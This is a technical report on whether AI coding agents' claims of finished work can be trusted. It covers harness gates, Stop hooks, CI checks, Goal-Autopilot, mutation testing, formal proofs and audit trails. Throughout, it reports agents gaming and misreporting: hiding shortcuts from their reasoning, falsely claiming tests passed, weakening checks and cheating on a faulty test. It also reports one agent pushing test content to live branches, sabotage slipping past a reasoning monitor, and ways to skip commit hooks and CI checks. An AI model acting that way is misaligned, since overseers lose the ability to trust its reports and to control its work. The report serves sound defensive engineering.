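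OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which predates GPT-6.2 Astra, has a section on "verbalized metagaming", reasoning in which the model considers how someone will grade or reward it. DeepSeek's remarks about the missing CI test resemble this. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Outsiders may also struggle to judge the card's reported results. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the card gave barely any details of an internal test for hallucinations (fluent statements with no basis), not even the number of test items.

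Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise assesses cheating, overreach and specification gaming (satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose). Google's most useful evidence on honesty comes from a training run that went wrong.

### Training models to admit failure

Penalising cheating can also suppress the evidence of it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) analyses a small training run, outside Google's production models, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally extended to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid part of the penalty by leaving its shortcuts out of that reasoning.

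In results quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the model used terms related to cheating 61% less often over the course of training, while features typical of cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of its shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause.

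This weakens any safeguard that relies on reading a model's reasoning. In a covert sabotage test of Fable 5 that Digital Applied reports, none of the model's sabotage escaped a monitor that read its reasoning, but 9.2% did when the model stopped narrating what it was doing. Training may put the same pressure on work reports. If a grader lowers a report's score for admitting a failed test, training can teach the model to omit the failure without improving the code.

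To separate the two incentives, OpenAI has tested a method it calls confessions. After the model answers, it writes a second account of whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. During training, a grader scores that account only for honesty, and nothing the model admits there, such as taking a shortcut, lowers the score for its answer.

After GPT-OSS-120B had dodged a required check, researchers asked it whether the task was complete and correct. Its reasoning acknowledged the problem in 92% of cases, but its answer did so in only 33%. Confession training addresses this gap and might narrow it. It helps much less when the model has misread a result and believes the work is sound, because the model is unaware of any error to confess.

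### An instruction to be honest is not a check

Telling an agent to "be honest" or "never claim a test passed unless you ran it" may help, but the model can disregard the instruction, like anything else in the conversation. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 strongly worded written instructions to work thoroughly and resist its tendency to stop early, but it often stopped early anyway. A checklist helped somewhat, so he set the harness to keep the agent working until it printed a statement that it had completed the list. Sometimes the agent printed the statement without completing the list, and the harness accepted it because it checked only for the words.

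Tool builders should therefore base their checks on evidence the agent does not write, such as an exit code or the contents of a commit. They can also make it easier for an agent to report failure honestly. In the prime-number task, the model had no legitimate way to earn full credit and nobody to tell about the faulty test. When the researchers gave it a tool for asking the user a question, cheating fell from 12.2% to 0.4%.

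## How can a tool be made to run a check before it says it is done?

A developer can have the harness, rather than the model, control when a job ends. In the basic loop, any message without a tool call ends the session, even if it falsely claims that all the tests pass. With a gate, the harness first runs a fixed command and ends the session only if the exit code shows that the command succeeded. Otherwise it returns the error to the model, which has to keep working or report that it is stuck.

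A gate guarantees only that a particular check ran and passed. The work can still be wrong if the check doesn't fully match what the user wanted, and most of the difficulty in building gates is writing checks that match well.

### Why the agent's own checking falls short

Agents that aren't required to check their work do so less often than you would expect from their reports. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested seven coding models in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*. After a turn in which an agent edited files, it ran a recognisable check before its next edit or the end of the run in only 6.2% to 13.6% of cases.

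An agent that runs a check can still explain away the result. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of models and harnesses, describes three runs in which the agent noticed a discrepancy and stopped anyway. It blamed its own test program, a fix it had already applied, or behavior that predated the task. In all three runs, the work later failed a test on the point the agent had dismissed.

Better feedback on single steps only slightly reduces false claims of completion. In the robot-control tasks of *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex did so in 70.9%. In a related test, telling the agent which of its actions had failed lowered the share from 87.5% to 81.2%. Robot control differs from programming, but in both an agent can carry out every step successfully and still miss the goal.

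For the same reason, a gate is useless if it relies on the agent's own verdict. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a trial of 54 work cycles in which the agent claimed an improvement every time. The measured change was zero or negative in 56% of them, but the gate used the agent's verdict and accepted all 54. The paper recommends that the agent propose the change and a separate program run the check on a known copy of the repository, using a command that someone chose before the agent saw any failures. Without that last rule, an agent could get past a failing test by choosing an easier one.

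The checking program should also not change the work it checks. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) explains that if a checker silently repaired a broken patch and then recorded a pass, nobody could tell afterwards what the agent had delivered.

### Where a gate can sit

| Place | What it can enforce | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent tries to stop | A script must pass before the turn ends | A script that crashes, or a user who switches it off |
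| At the commit | A script must pass before Git saves the snapshot | Anyone who adds one option to the command |
| Before the merge, in CI | Named checks must pass on the proposed commit | Skipped checks and, by default, administrators |
| At release | A second person must approve, or a trial deployment must succeed | An approver who reads only the report |

Claude Code, Codex and the AI code editor Cursor all let developers add scripts, known as hooks, that run at set points in a session. In Claude Code, a Stop hook runs when the agent finishes responding. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, if the script exits with code 2, Claude Code passes its error message to the agent, which then continues working. Another hook can prevent an agent from marking an item on its task list as complete while the tests for that item fail.

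A developer can easily install a Stop hook that blocks nothing. Exit code 1, the conventional code for failure, lets the agent stop. Pytest returns 1 when tests fail, so a hook that runs only pytest won't block the agent. The developer needs a short script that turns every failure into exit code 2. A hook that crashes or points to a missing file also lets the agent stop. For other events, a setting makes Claude Code block when a hook fails, but it has no effect on Stop hooks because, as Anthropic explains, the agent can't repair a hook that won't run. Claude Code also ends the turn once the hook has sent the agent back eight times in a row without the agent using a tool.

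A Stop hook runs after the agent has written its report, so a user may read "Fixed" before the check fails. Users can also turn off their own hooks, but not those an administrator has installed through the organisation's managed settings, so managed hooks are better for a company-wide rule.

Codex has a similar Stop hook, which OpenAI's reference lists as running at the turn level. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Hooks After GA* (2026) explains that a script can force the agent to continue by returning the decision "block" with a reason. Cursor's documentation also describes hooks that can observe, block or modify what the agent does. In *Hooks*, a feature request on Cursor's forum, a user complains that the stop hook fires after every turn instead of at the end of the task. A full test run is premature when a turn ends with a question to the user.

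Claude Code also offers a less strict check, the `/goal` command. The user types a condition, and after each turn a second, smaller model judges whether the agent has met it, has not met it yet, or never can. Anthropic notes that this model runs no commands and reads no files. It relies only on what the agent has brought into the conversation, so trimmed output of the kind that led one agent to report "All clean" could also mislead it. Anthropic recommends conditions that state how to prove they have been met, such as "`npm test` exits 0". Agentic Software Engineering's *Verify*, a guide for developers, ranks the options by strictness, from a request in the prompt, through `/goal`, to a Stop hook that runs the tests as a script.

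Commit hooks work with any agent, because Git itself runs them and cancels the commit if the script fails. They help catch problems early but are unreliable as a final check. An agent or a person can skip the usual pre-commit check with `--no-verify`, and Git doesn't copy the hooks when someone clones a repository.

A required CI check is harder to avoid, since it runs on another machine and the hosting service controls the merge. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes how a project can refuse any merge until named checks have passed. The defaults leave gaps here too. A skipped check counts as passing, and administrators are exempt unless the project says otherwise. Anyone with write access, including an agent, can also set a check's status unless the project accepts results from only one named app. A CI gate with these gaps closed would have caught a false claim that the tests passed.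 It would not have caught the merge that an agent pushed to the wrong branch, because the pull request had no new commit to test.

Release gates apply after the code is finished. A GitHub project can require changes to deploy successfully to a trial environment before they are merged. It can also require approval of the latest changes by someone other than the person who pushed them, so if an agent pushes under a developer's account, someone other than that developer must approve. A release gate could also have compared the commits automatically before an agent reported its fix as "deployed and healthy".

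### Goal-Autopilot

*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, June 2026) describes a system built on the rule that an unsupervised agent can reach "done" only through checks that ran and passed. The paper proves that false success is impossible under three assumptions, and an experiment in it shows how hard one of them is to meet.

The system first has a language model turn the user's goal into a finite-state machine, a set of stages with rules for moving between them. Each stage has a gate, a command that can fail. A scheduler then starts a fresh agent session at regular intervals. Each session reads the saved state, does one piece of work, runs the gate for the current stage, and saves the literal result. If the gate passed, the machine moves to the next stage. If not, the agent applies a known fix or tries again, up to a limit. A run can end only in DONE or in STALL, which openly marks the work as unfinished.

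Starting afresh each time also keeps old conversation from piling up. An ordinary agent rereads its whole history at every step, so its total reading grows with the square of the number of steps. Each Autopilot session reads only the state file, so the total grows in proportion to the number of steps.

To state the theorem, let G be the condition the user actually wants, and let g(s) be the condition that the gate at stage s is supposed to establish. Deng makes three assumptions:

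- **Gate soundness:** whenever the check at stage s passes, g(s) is true.
- **Floor enforcement:** the program can reach DONE only by steps whose checks actually ran and passed.
- **Plan coverage:** on every path to DONE, the conditions g(s) taken together imply G.

The No-False-Success theorem is that, under these assumptions, any run that ends in DONE has achieved G.

If a run ends in DONE, then every check along its path ran and passed, by floor enforcement. Every g(s) along the path is therefore true, by gate soundness. Those conditions together imply G, by plan coverage, so G is true.

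A check that wrongly rejects good work can therefore cause a stall but never a false success. This holds however confident the agent is and whatever it reports.

The proof depends entirely on its assumptions, and some are harder to meet than others. Floor enforcement is a property of a small, ordinary program, which a developer can inspect and test. Gate soundness depends on what g(s) means. If g(s) means only that a certain command exits with zero, soundness is nearly automatic, and plan coverage is the only hard assumption left. If g(s) means that British dates come out right, the gate can be unsound because a weak test may pass when the dates are wrong.

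The proof also assumes that a condition stays true once its gate has passed. But a later stage may edit the same file and make the condition false. A careful plan therefore ends by rerunning all the earlier checks on the finished version.

### How every gate can pass while the bug remains

Suppose a developer gives such a system the booking-site bug, in which 03/04/2026 comes out as 4 March. The model might produce this plan:

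| Stage | Gate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change how the site reads dates | `dates.py` has changed and loads without an error | Pass |
| Keep existing features working | The 42 tests exit with code 0 | Pass |
| Clean up | The code checker exits with code 0 | Pass |

The agent then writes the same faulty fix as before, which reads the month first whenever it can. All three gates run and pass, the machine reaches DONE, and the next customer who types 03/04/2026 still gets 4 March. Plan coverage failed because no gate tests the reported date. Each check verified what it was meant to, and the program skipped none of them.

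The plan is missing one gate, a test that uses the customer's own date. The old code fails this test. If the plan included it, the month-first version couldn't reach DONE.

Plans went wrong in a similar way in Deng's early trials. One weak model, asked for a file `hello.py` with a test, planned a file named `hellopy.py` and left out the test. Asked for a calculator that safely rejects malicious input, it planned a function that adds two numbers. The agent then passed every gate in these plans and declared success. These were the only genuine false successes in the 84 runs.

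Deng's remedy was to audit the plan before any work begins. A 61-line script compares the goal with the plan and looks for missing file names, tests and rules about rejecting bad input. If the plan passes, a language model checks it against the goal for missing requirements. The script would accept the date plan above because it doesn't compare dates. The model might notice that 03/04/2026 is missing, but only if the developer had included it in the request. If the request was just "fix the date bug", the audit would have no specific date to look for in the plan.

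Checks that are easy to automate often don't cover the whole request. In Wang and colleagues' agent-building tasks, 113 runs of the finished products passed a basic validity check that the product ran and produced the required files. In 33 of those runs, the product still had a fault serious enough for the scoring rules to cap its mark.

### What the experiment found

The main experiment used 70 tasks. Twenty were small "trap" tasks with a tempting wrong solution, and 50 came from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems from open-source projects. Deng ran each task five times with each combination of three models and three systems, for a total of 3,150 runs, with ten minutes for each run. The systems were Autopilot and two comparisons, Reflexion and StateFlow. Reflexion has the agent review its own attempts and try again. StateFlow uses a state machine like Autopilot's but doesn't require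 gates to pass before DONE. Deng checked the work with tests that the agents never saw.

| Result | Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and declared done | 80 | 92 | 293 |
| **False success** | **10 (0.95%)** | **85 (8.10%)** | **263 (25.05%)** |
| Correct but never declared | 32 | 199 | 6 |
| Stopped without claiming success | 928 | 674 | 488 |
| Share of "done" declarations that were false | 11% | 48% | 47% |

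(Deng's own table lists 85 correct runs for Autopilot, but its row then adds up to 1,055 instead of 1,050, and the percentages in the text give 80.)

The last row matters most to a user who sees "done." Autopilot's declarations were far more reliable than the others', though one in nine was still wrong. The count of false successes may be slightly low, because Deng classed three more runs as stalls even though their files recorded "done" and the hidden tests had rejected the work. Including them would raise the false-success rate to 1.24%.

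The contrast was greatest on SWE-bench Lite, where Autopilot falsely claimed success in 0.67% of runs, compared with 10.27% for Reflexion and 33.73% for StateFlow. But Autopilot solved none of these tasks. It stalled in 745 of 750 runs and falsely claimed success in the other five.

Most of those stalls had little to do with gates catching bad patches. Across both kinds of task, the audit rejected the plan in 866 runs before the agent had done any work. Only 183 stalls came from trap tasks, so at least 683 of the 750 SWE-bench Lite runs never got started. A system that refused every job would have had no false successes. StateFlow had no such audit, so comparing against it can't separate the effect of enforced gates from the effect of the audit, though Deng presents it as a control that isolates the gates. The experiment is good evidence that a system can be built to stop instead of falsely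 reporting success, but weak evidence about how well gates work on difficult software once an agent is allowed to try.

On easier tasks, the gates made no measurable difference to honesty. The trap tasks produced false success in 1.67% of Autopilot's runs and 3.33% of StateFlow's, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier trial, two stronger models solved all seven tasks with both Autopilot and a plain agent loop, so there were no failures for the gates to catch.

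The gates could still keep a tool from declaring correct work done. In a pilot with four simple tasks, both systems wrote correct code for all four. The plain agent declared all of them done, but Autopilot declared only two, because its 15 minutes ran out before the last gates had run. The 32 undeclared successes in the main experiment show the same problem.

A careless gate can create false success, as an accident during the research showed. In the first run of the main experiment, Reflexion and StateFlow appeared to make false claims every time, but no model had run. Their scripts had passed the agent program an option it rejected, hidden the error, and exited with code 0, which the benchmark counted as a claim of success. Deng became suspicious because the result was too uniform, and notes that a subtler fault producing a plausible 30% rate of false claims would have gone unnoticed.

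### Refusing less and finishing more

A tool can report its work honestly without completing so much less of it. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tested a gate on a live data service whose sites take time to synchronise. One task was to copy a file to a named site and confirm that it had arrived. The service could accept the request well before the file arrived, much as a program can accept a command without producing the result the user wanted.

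A person decided beforehand that the transfer would count as successful if the target site held the right number of bytes within 30 seconds. A program outside the agent's session checked this every three seconds. If the condition wasn't met, the harness checked why. If the agent had named the wrong site, the harness sent it back with the correct one. If the transfer was just slow, the harness waited.

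Without the gate, agents falsely reported success in 21 of 56 runs under normal conditions. In 20 of those 21, they had first checked something, such as the status of the transfer job, or the size of the whole folder rather than the file. With the gate, all 56 runs finished and met the condition, 29 of them after a failed first attempt. In another 56 runs, the researchers deliberately delayed the transfer past the deadline. The gate eventually confirmed 53 of these and ended the other three, marking them as unverified. Later checks contradicted none of the 109 confirmed completions.

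This success was limited to simple tasks, and a person had written the right condition for each type. The later checks used the same condition, so they could not have caught a file of the right size with the wrong contents. Even so, Orzechowski and colleagues avoided the heavy losses of Goal-Autopilot because their gate defined success well and provided a useful next step after a failure. When they gave the agents the exact condition in advance, missed deadlines fell from 23 to 8 out of 56, but the agents still reported six of the eight failures as complete.

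### Cost, delay and the value of stopping

The gate on the data service raised model costs by 5% to 17% in the two cases where Orzechowski and colleagues could measure it. The checks were cheap, and most of the extra work came from repeated attempts.

Gates that only tell the agent to look again can cost much more. Zhang and colleagues tested several gates that ran no tests but rejected the agent's first attempt to finish and told it to continue. Average success rates on two coding benchmarks rose by 2.1 to 6.2 percentage points, while costs rose to between 1.48 and 1.76 times the original. The extra work could also do damage. One agent, asked to recheck a finished website deployment, pushed test content to the live branches and left it there, failing a task it had passed in a run without the request. A gate that runs a script avoids some of this because it reopens the work only when something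 has failed.

The main drawback of running checks in CI is the wait. Under GitHub's strict setting, a branch must include the latest version of main before it can merge, so each merge by a colleague may force another test run. The looser setting avoids those reruns but can let through two changes that work separately but break together. Many teams run a few fast tests whenever the agent tries to stop, and run the full suite only at the merge.

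When no gate can determine whether the work is done, the system has to either stop or guess. Let q be the chance that an unverified "done" is wrong, F the loss from a false success, and S the loss from stopping, including the time someone needs to pick up the job. Stopping has the lower average loss when q × F is greater than S. At StateFlow's error rate of 47%, this means stopping is better if F is more than about twice S. On the booking site, half an hour of a developer's time is a small loss compared with days of wrong bookings, so the agent should stop. For a prototype that the developer is about to try anyway, the loss from guessing is little more than the loss from stopping, and guessing may save time.

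Developers have a reason to switch off a gate that keeps blocking good work, and Goal-Autopilot has a setting that lets them. In one of Deng's pilots, the audit blocked 7 of 28 runs by the four better-performing models, mostly on two tasks with long lists of requirements.

A gate should also let the agent stop and admit that it hasn't passed. An agent that can finish only by passing a test has a reason to tamper with the test. In the experiment with the faulty prime-number test, cheating almost disappeared once the model could ask the user a question. The "impossible" verdict in Claude Code's `/goal` command serves this purpose. Developers who write their own Stop hooks can similarly let the session end either when the tests pass or when the agent states which check failed, and have the harness mark the second case as unfinished.

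## What does a passing test fail to show?

Even with a gate in place, a passing test shows only that the code gave the expected results for the test's inputs and under its conditions. An agent can truthfully report the pass and still be wrong about whether the work is done.

### How a real pass supports a wrong conclusion

A passing test often checks some behavior other than the bug. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, give the example of an agent that has to fix how a routine formats dates for different regions. The agent writes a test that checks only that the output is text. The test passes, but would have passed on the old code too. In their experiments, 46.0% of the passing checks they could compare with the developer's fix gave no evidence that the agent had fixed the bug.

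A test may also replace part of the program with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared answers. A mock lets a test run without a live payment service, for example, but a pass shows nothing about the real service. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests* (2026) analysed more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 and found that coding agents were more likely than other contributors to add mocks to tests. That alone does not make the tests bad, but Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes five repairs in which the agent's own test script, built around stand-ins, passed even on the original faulty code. One script loaded the real Django web framework but mocked the database results, so the code meant to sort them never ran.

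A harder problem arises when the agent misunderstands the request and bases both the code and the test on that misunderstanding. An agent that assumes American dates would write a test expecting 03/04/2026 to mean March 4, and the faulty booking site would pass it. Park (2026), in *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, examined 2,980 failures on 45 difficult tasks for Turing, a company that builds training data for AI models. In 65.4% of the failures, the agent had run its own checks, read them as passing and declared success. One agent was working on a database spread over several machines, where each deletion leaves a marker so that a machine that missed it cannot restore the old value. The agent ignored the markers and reported that all 14 end-to-end tests passed, but none of the tests involved a machine that had missed a deletion.

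Turing chose these tasks for their difficulty, so the 65.4% rate does not apply to everyday work. Agents ran a check in 76.4% of successful attempts and 76.8% of failed ones, so whether an agent had checked its work did not help predict whether the work was right.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports that agents sometimes weaken a check to fit the code. Passing the weakened check does not show that the code meets the original requirement.

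### Passing runs before failed submissions

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how often a passing run comes before a failure. They turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. A language model wrote the specification for each request from tests the project's developers had added, which the agent never saw. After each submission, a separate grader ran those tests without telling the agent the result. The next request began in a new conversation, starting from the code the agent had left. The ten models completed between 66% and 84% of individual requests, but on average 51% of chains ended with every hidden test passing.

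Cuadron and Gupta sampled 300 failed and 300 accepted submissions to find out what agents had done before submitting. The submissions came from five models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. They were taken from earlier runs, in which a single conversation covered the whole chain and the chain stopped at its first failure. The researchers used fixed text-matching rules to classify the commands, test output and closing messages.

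In 184 of the 300 failures, the agent claimed success and its last test run had passed. In 93 of those 184, that run was the repository's own test suite, and in the others it was a script the agent had written or a selection of tests. About half of the accepted submissions also had a passing last run and a claim of success, so the combination did not distinguish good work from bad.

In at least 43 of the 300 failures, the agent submitted its work even though its own output had last shown a specific test failing, and that same test later failed in grading. The true number may be higher, because agents often print only a summary of their test results. Blocking submission while the named test was failing could have stopped these cases, but it would not help when every test the agent can run is passing.

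The pattern was similar across all 55,487 submissions from the ten models' first attempts in the main experiment. Agents ran tests before 97% of submissions. The failure rate was 8.6% overall and 8.3% after a passing test run.

The repository's test suite can pass because it has no test for what the agent broke. In cleo, a library for building command-line programs, GPT-5.6 had added three decorators, which are short labels placed above a function. Two of them could each register a command on their own. Asked in a new conversation to make the decorators work together, GPT-5.6 found them in the project's history, decided there was no earlier behavior to preserve, and rewrote them so that those two no longer worked alone. It reported that all 41 application tests passed. The new hidden test also passed, but two tests from the previous request failed. A team would catch this kind of error by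 adding each accepted change's tests to its suite.

A second AI judge reran disputed cases from the main experiment and attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests, about one in six, to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it, rather than to agent errors.

### Facts, scope and obligations

Gao separates three things an agent has to do with a test result: preserve the facts, interpret their scope, and carry out the checks the request calls for. On the booking site, the fact is that 42 tests passed on a particular commit. Interpreting the scope means recognising that none of them used a date whose day and month could be confused. The check still to be carried out is a test with such a date.

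Gao tested whether models could get from facts to a sound judgment, using 25 checks from 13 repair tasks. The study varied the scope of the question and the rule for answering it, and ran each of the four combinations twice on two models. In one combination, Qwen3 reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 answers but gave the correct verdict in only 32 of those 40. In the other eight, it wrongly declined to decide. The other model, Qwen2.5, got too many facts wrong for its verdicts to reveal much.

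A second study used 16 checks and varied whether the models saw complete records of the results and the text of the original issue. Of 128 planned answers, 122 had a usable verdict, and every verdict was correct. But 16 of those answers misreported facts, and another 11 claimed more than the evidence allowed. A grader that looked only at the verdict would have missed all 27 problems. These were small studies of older models, so the rates are weak evidence about current coding agents, but the results support scoring an agent's facts and claims separately from its verdict.

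Even an accurately reported, relevant test can mislead if the wrong operation made it pass. Programs often hold output back and send it in batches, and a command called flush sends it immediately. In one Django bug, calling flush on a particular object did nothing. The official test wrote some text, called flush, wrote more text, and then checked whether a flush had reached the underlying output at any point. Qwen3-Coder made every write trigger a flush but left the flush command broken, and the test passed. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the test called flush, the same patch failed. The patch also crashed on outputs that accept text but have no flush command, which the old code had handled.

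### Tests that fail before the fix

The simplest way to catch an irrelevant test is to run it on the old code as well. A test for a bug should fail before the fix and pass after it, which developers call red-then-green. The harness checks this automatically by restoring the old program and keeping the new test. It must also distinguish failures caused by the bug from unrelated crashes, because a test that calls a newly added function will fail on the old code whether or not it detects the bug.

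*ADAPT* (2026), a system for testing pull requests, uses test results from the old and new versions of the code to guide the agent. If no test passes on the new version, the agent gets a message that its expected values are probably wrong or that it is testing the wrong behavior. If no test fails on the old version, it gets a message that the test is too general to detect the change.

Xu and Wu tried this kind of feedback on 110 repair tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol. Without it, 23.8% of runs ended with a patch whose only comparable passing checks gave no evidence of a fix. A general reminder to consider whether the check was relevant lowered this to 21.4%. Reporting whether the check also passed on the old code lowered it to 13.6%, and the extra test runs took a median of 11 seconds per session. The share of bugs fixed barely changed, from 65.9% to 66.8%, so the feedback improved the agents' evidence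 more than their code. On a smaller set of tasks with GPT-5.6 Terra, the general reminder worked about as well as reporting the result on the old code.

A test that fails before a fix and passes after it can still miss the bug. Suppose the old booking site always read the month first, so it rejected 25/12/2026. A test with that date fails on the old code and passes on the agent's faulty fix, which switches to day-first order only when the first number can't be a month. The fix still reads 03/04/2026 as March 4 instead of April 3. The Django flush test had the same weakness, since it failed on the original code and passed on both the bad patch and the official fix.

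A test can also fit the agent's solution too closely. Of the checks that failed on the buggy code and passed on the agent's patch, 26.9% also failed on the developer's own fix. A team that made such a test permanent could later block a good change.

### Tests the agent never sees

If someone other than the agent writes tests from the original request, the tests are less likely to reflect the agent's misunderstanding of it. Keeping the tests outside the repository and running them on a separate machine against the submitted commit prevents the agent from tailoring its code to them. The drawback is the extra work of writing them.

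Such tests are useful even when they report only pass or fail. When Cuadron and Gupta's grader returned only a message that verification had failed, and allowed one repair after each failed request, average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. But with these repairs, the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

More detailed feedback helps agents more. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as rejecting the code three times without saying why. But an agent that knows which test failed can write code just to pass that test, so a team that gives such details should keep other tests hidden from the agent.

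### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The copies are known as mutants, and a test "kills" a mutant if it fails on it. The mutation score is

mutation score = number of mutants killed ÷ number of mutants tested.

Testers try to leave out mutants that behave exactly like the original, because no test could kill them.

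Take a correct function that reads British dates and rejects impossible ones. Here are four mutants and four tests, each of which passes on the correct function:

| Mutant | 25/12/2026 | 05/05/2026 | 03/04/2026 | 31/02/2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reads the month first | Killed | Survives | Killed | Survives |
| Reads the month first unless it would exceed 12 | Survives | Survives | Killed | Survives |
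| Always returns the year 2026 | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Turns 31 February into 3 March | Survives | Survives | Survives | Killed |

The first two tests kill one of the four mutants, a score of 25%. Adding the customer's date raises the score to 50%, and adding the impossible date raises it to 75%. Killing the last mutant requires a date in another year, such as 03/04/2027.

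In practice the tool starts from the agent's code, which may be wrong. If that code is the faulty fix, one possible mutant correctly reads the day first every time. With only the first two tests, this mutant survives, and a developer can see that no test checks how the code reads 03/04/2026. But if the agent has written a test that expects March 4, that test kills the correct mutant and raises the score. Mutation testing measures how sensitive the tests are to code changes, so someone still has to check that the expected answers are right.

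*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) graded complete test suites that agents had written from specifications of 165 applications. It ran the suites against mutants, which are versions of an application each designed to break one requirement, with an average of 74 per application. Claude Opus 5's suites caught 55.5% of the mutants and GPT-6 Astra's caught 50.1%, while the other four models stayed below 40%. On the correct program, 96.1% of Opus 5's tests passed. The agents were better at building the software than at testing it, and when Opus 5 wrote the applications itself, its code passed 91.8% of the reference tests. In a typical miss, a mutant of a search tool that accepts several files ignored the second file, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't catch it because its test supplied only one.

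The benchmark is hard by design, since most of its mutants could each be killed by only one reference test. Agents scored higher in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), but it used different mutants, so the scores are not comparable. In that paper, Claude's tests had a mutation score of 75.2%, Cursor's 64.7% and Codex's 54.6%, compared with 56.6% for tests written by people. Claude's tests ran 90.5% of the lines of code, well above their mutation score, because a test can run a line without checking what it does.

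Salesforce's *VIBEPASS* found a similar gap in twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. When asked for an input that would expose a known bug, they produced a valid input 86.4% of the time but a test that exposed the bug only 61.3% of the time.

### Checking many inputs

A property-based test checks a rule that should hold for every input by trying it on many generated ones. Besides the rule, it needs a generator of valid inputs and an oracle, which is a way to tell whether a result is right. For the booking site, the generator could pick random dates and write them in British order, and the rule could be that the site reads each one back as the original date.

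The faulty fix gets a date wrong whenever the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month. This affects 12 × 12 − 12 = 132 of the 365 days in an ordinary year, or about 36%. A test with ten random dates would therefore miss the bug only about 1% of the time. But if the test used the site's own code to write the dates, and that code also put the month first, the errors would cancel out and every date would pass.

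*PBT-Bench* (2026) tested whether agents could write property-based tests for 40 Python libraries, including ones for dates and times. The researchers had planted bugs that the libraries' own tests missed, and the best agent found 83% of them. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) used two systems in which models write these tests to look for bugs in ten established programs, including databases and compilers. They filed 180 bug reports, of which 44 duplicated other people's reports, and maintainers have confirmed 65 of the rest. Neither study measured how many bugs the method finds in code that agents wrote.

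Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and looks for differences. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly* (2025) used this to compare AI-written patches that had passed their benchmark tests with the developers' own fixes, and found suspicious differences in 29.6% of the patches. On average, running all the developers' tests would have missed 82.7% of these.

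*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that two correct patches may return different permissible answers or differ in how they treat inputs that the specification doesn't mention. A difference is therefore not always an error, and someone has to compare each one with the requirement. A developer fixing a new bug has no finished fix to compare against, but can compare the new code with the old on behavior that should stay the same. That comparison is well suited to catching changes that break earlier work, as in the cleo case.

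### Formal proof

Tests cover some inputs, while a formal proof can cover every input the specification allows. Someone writes the specification in a precise mathematical language, and a program called a verifier checks that the code meets it. The agent may write the proof, but its confidence doesn't affect whether the verifier accepts it.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) built formal specifications for 500 real programming issues and used them to check patches by Claude Opus 4.8. About a quarter of the patches that had passed every hidden test were still wrong on some input. The model resolved 85.0% of issues without a specification and 95.1% when given a correct one. When it wrote its own, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed the researchers' audit, and the others usually failed because they covered only part of the required behavior.

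On the booking site, for example, a weak specification might require the result to keep the year the customer typed and to use the typed day and month in either order. The faulty fix satisfies this for every valid date, so a verifier would correctly certify it, even though the site would still read 03/04/2026 as March 4 instead of April 3. The specification needs to require that the result's day is the typed day and its month is the typed month.

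An overly strict specification can make correct code fail verification, as *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) notes. Human-curated specifications can also contain errors. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write whole repositories and prove them correct, let agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong, which exposed errors in both. Current agents still fall short on the benchmark's main task.

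Philipp's project shows how much agents can do with a strong verifier and what that verifier can miss. Agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a large collection of security software, and the verifier confirmed 49,280 conditions. For most components, these conditions ruled out crashes and memory errors but did not establish that the component computed the right result. In a program for secure remote connections, an agent swapped two inputs while deriving the encryption keys. Every proof still succeeded because nobody had specified the order of the inputs. The connection opened normally, and the error appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

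## What record shows which code actually ran?

A test result is useful only if someone can confirm that the test ran and which version of the code it ran on. This requires an audit trail, a record of what ran that is separate from the agent's own account.

### Who writes the record, and who can change it

Suppose the agent working on the booking site has just replied, "Fixed, all 42 tests pass." Five kinds of record bear on that sentence. They run here from the easiest for the agent to falsify to the hardest:

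| Record | Who writes it | Who could alter it | What it establishes about the date fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | The model | The model | The agent wrote the sentence |
| The harness's log of tool calls | The harness | Anyone who can edit the log file, often including the agent | The agent requested a test run and got this output back |
| A process log | The operating system | An administrator of the machine | The test program started at this time, in this directory |
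| A CI run | The CI service | An administrator of the service | The tests passed on this commit, on a clean machine |
| A signed build statement | The build service | Whoever holds the signing key | The file behind the live site came from this commit |

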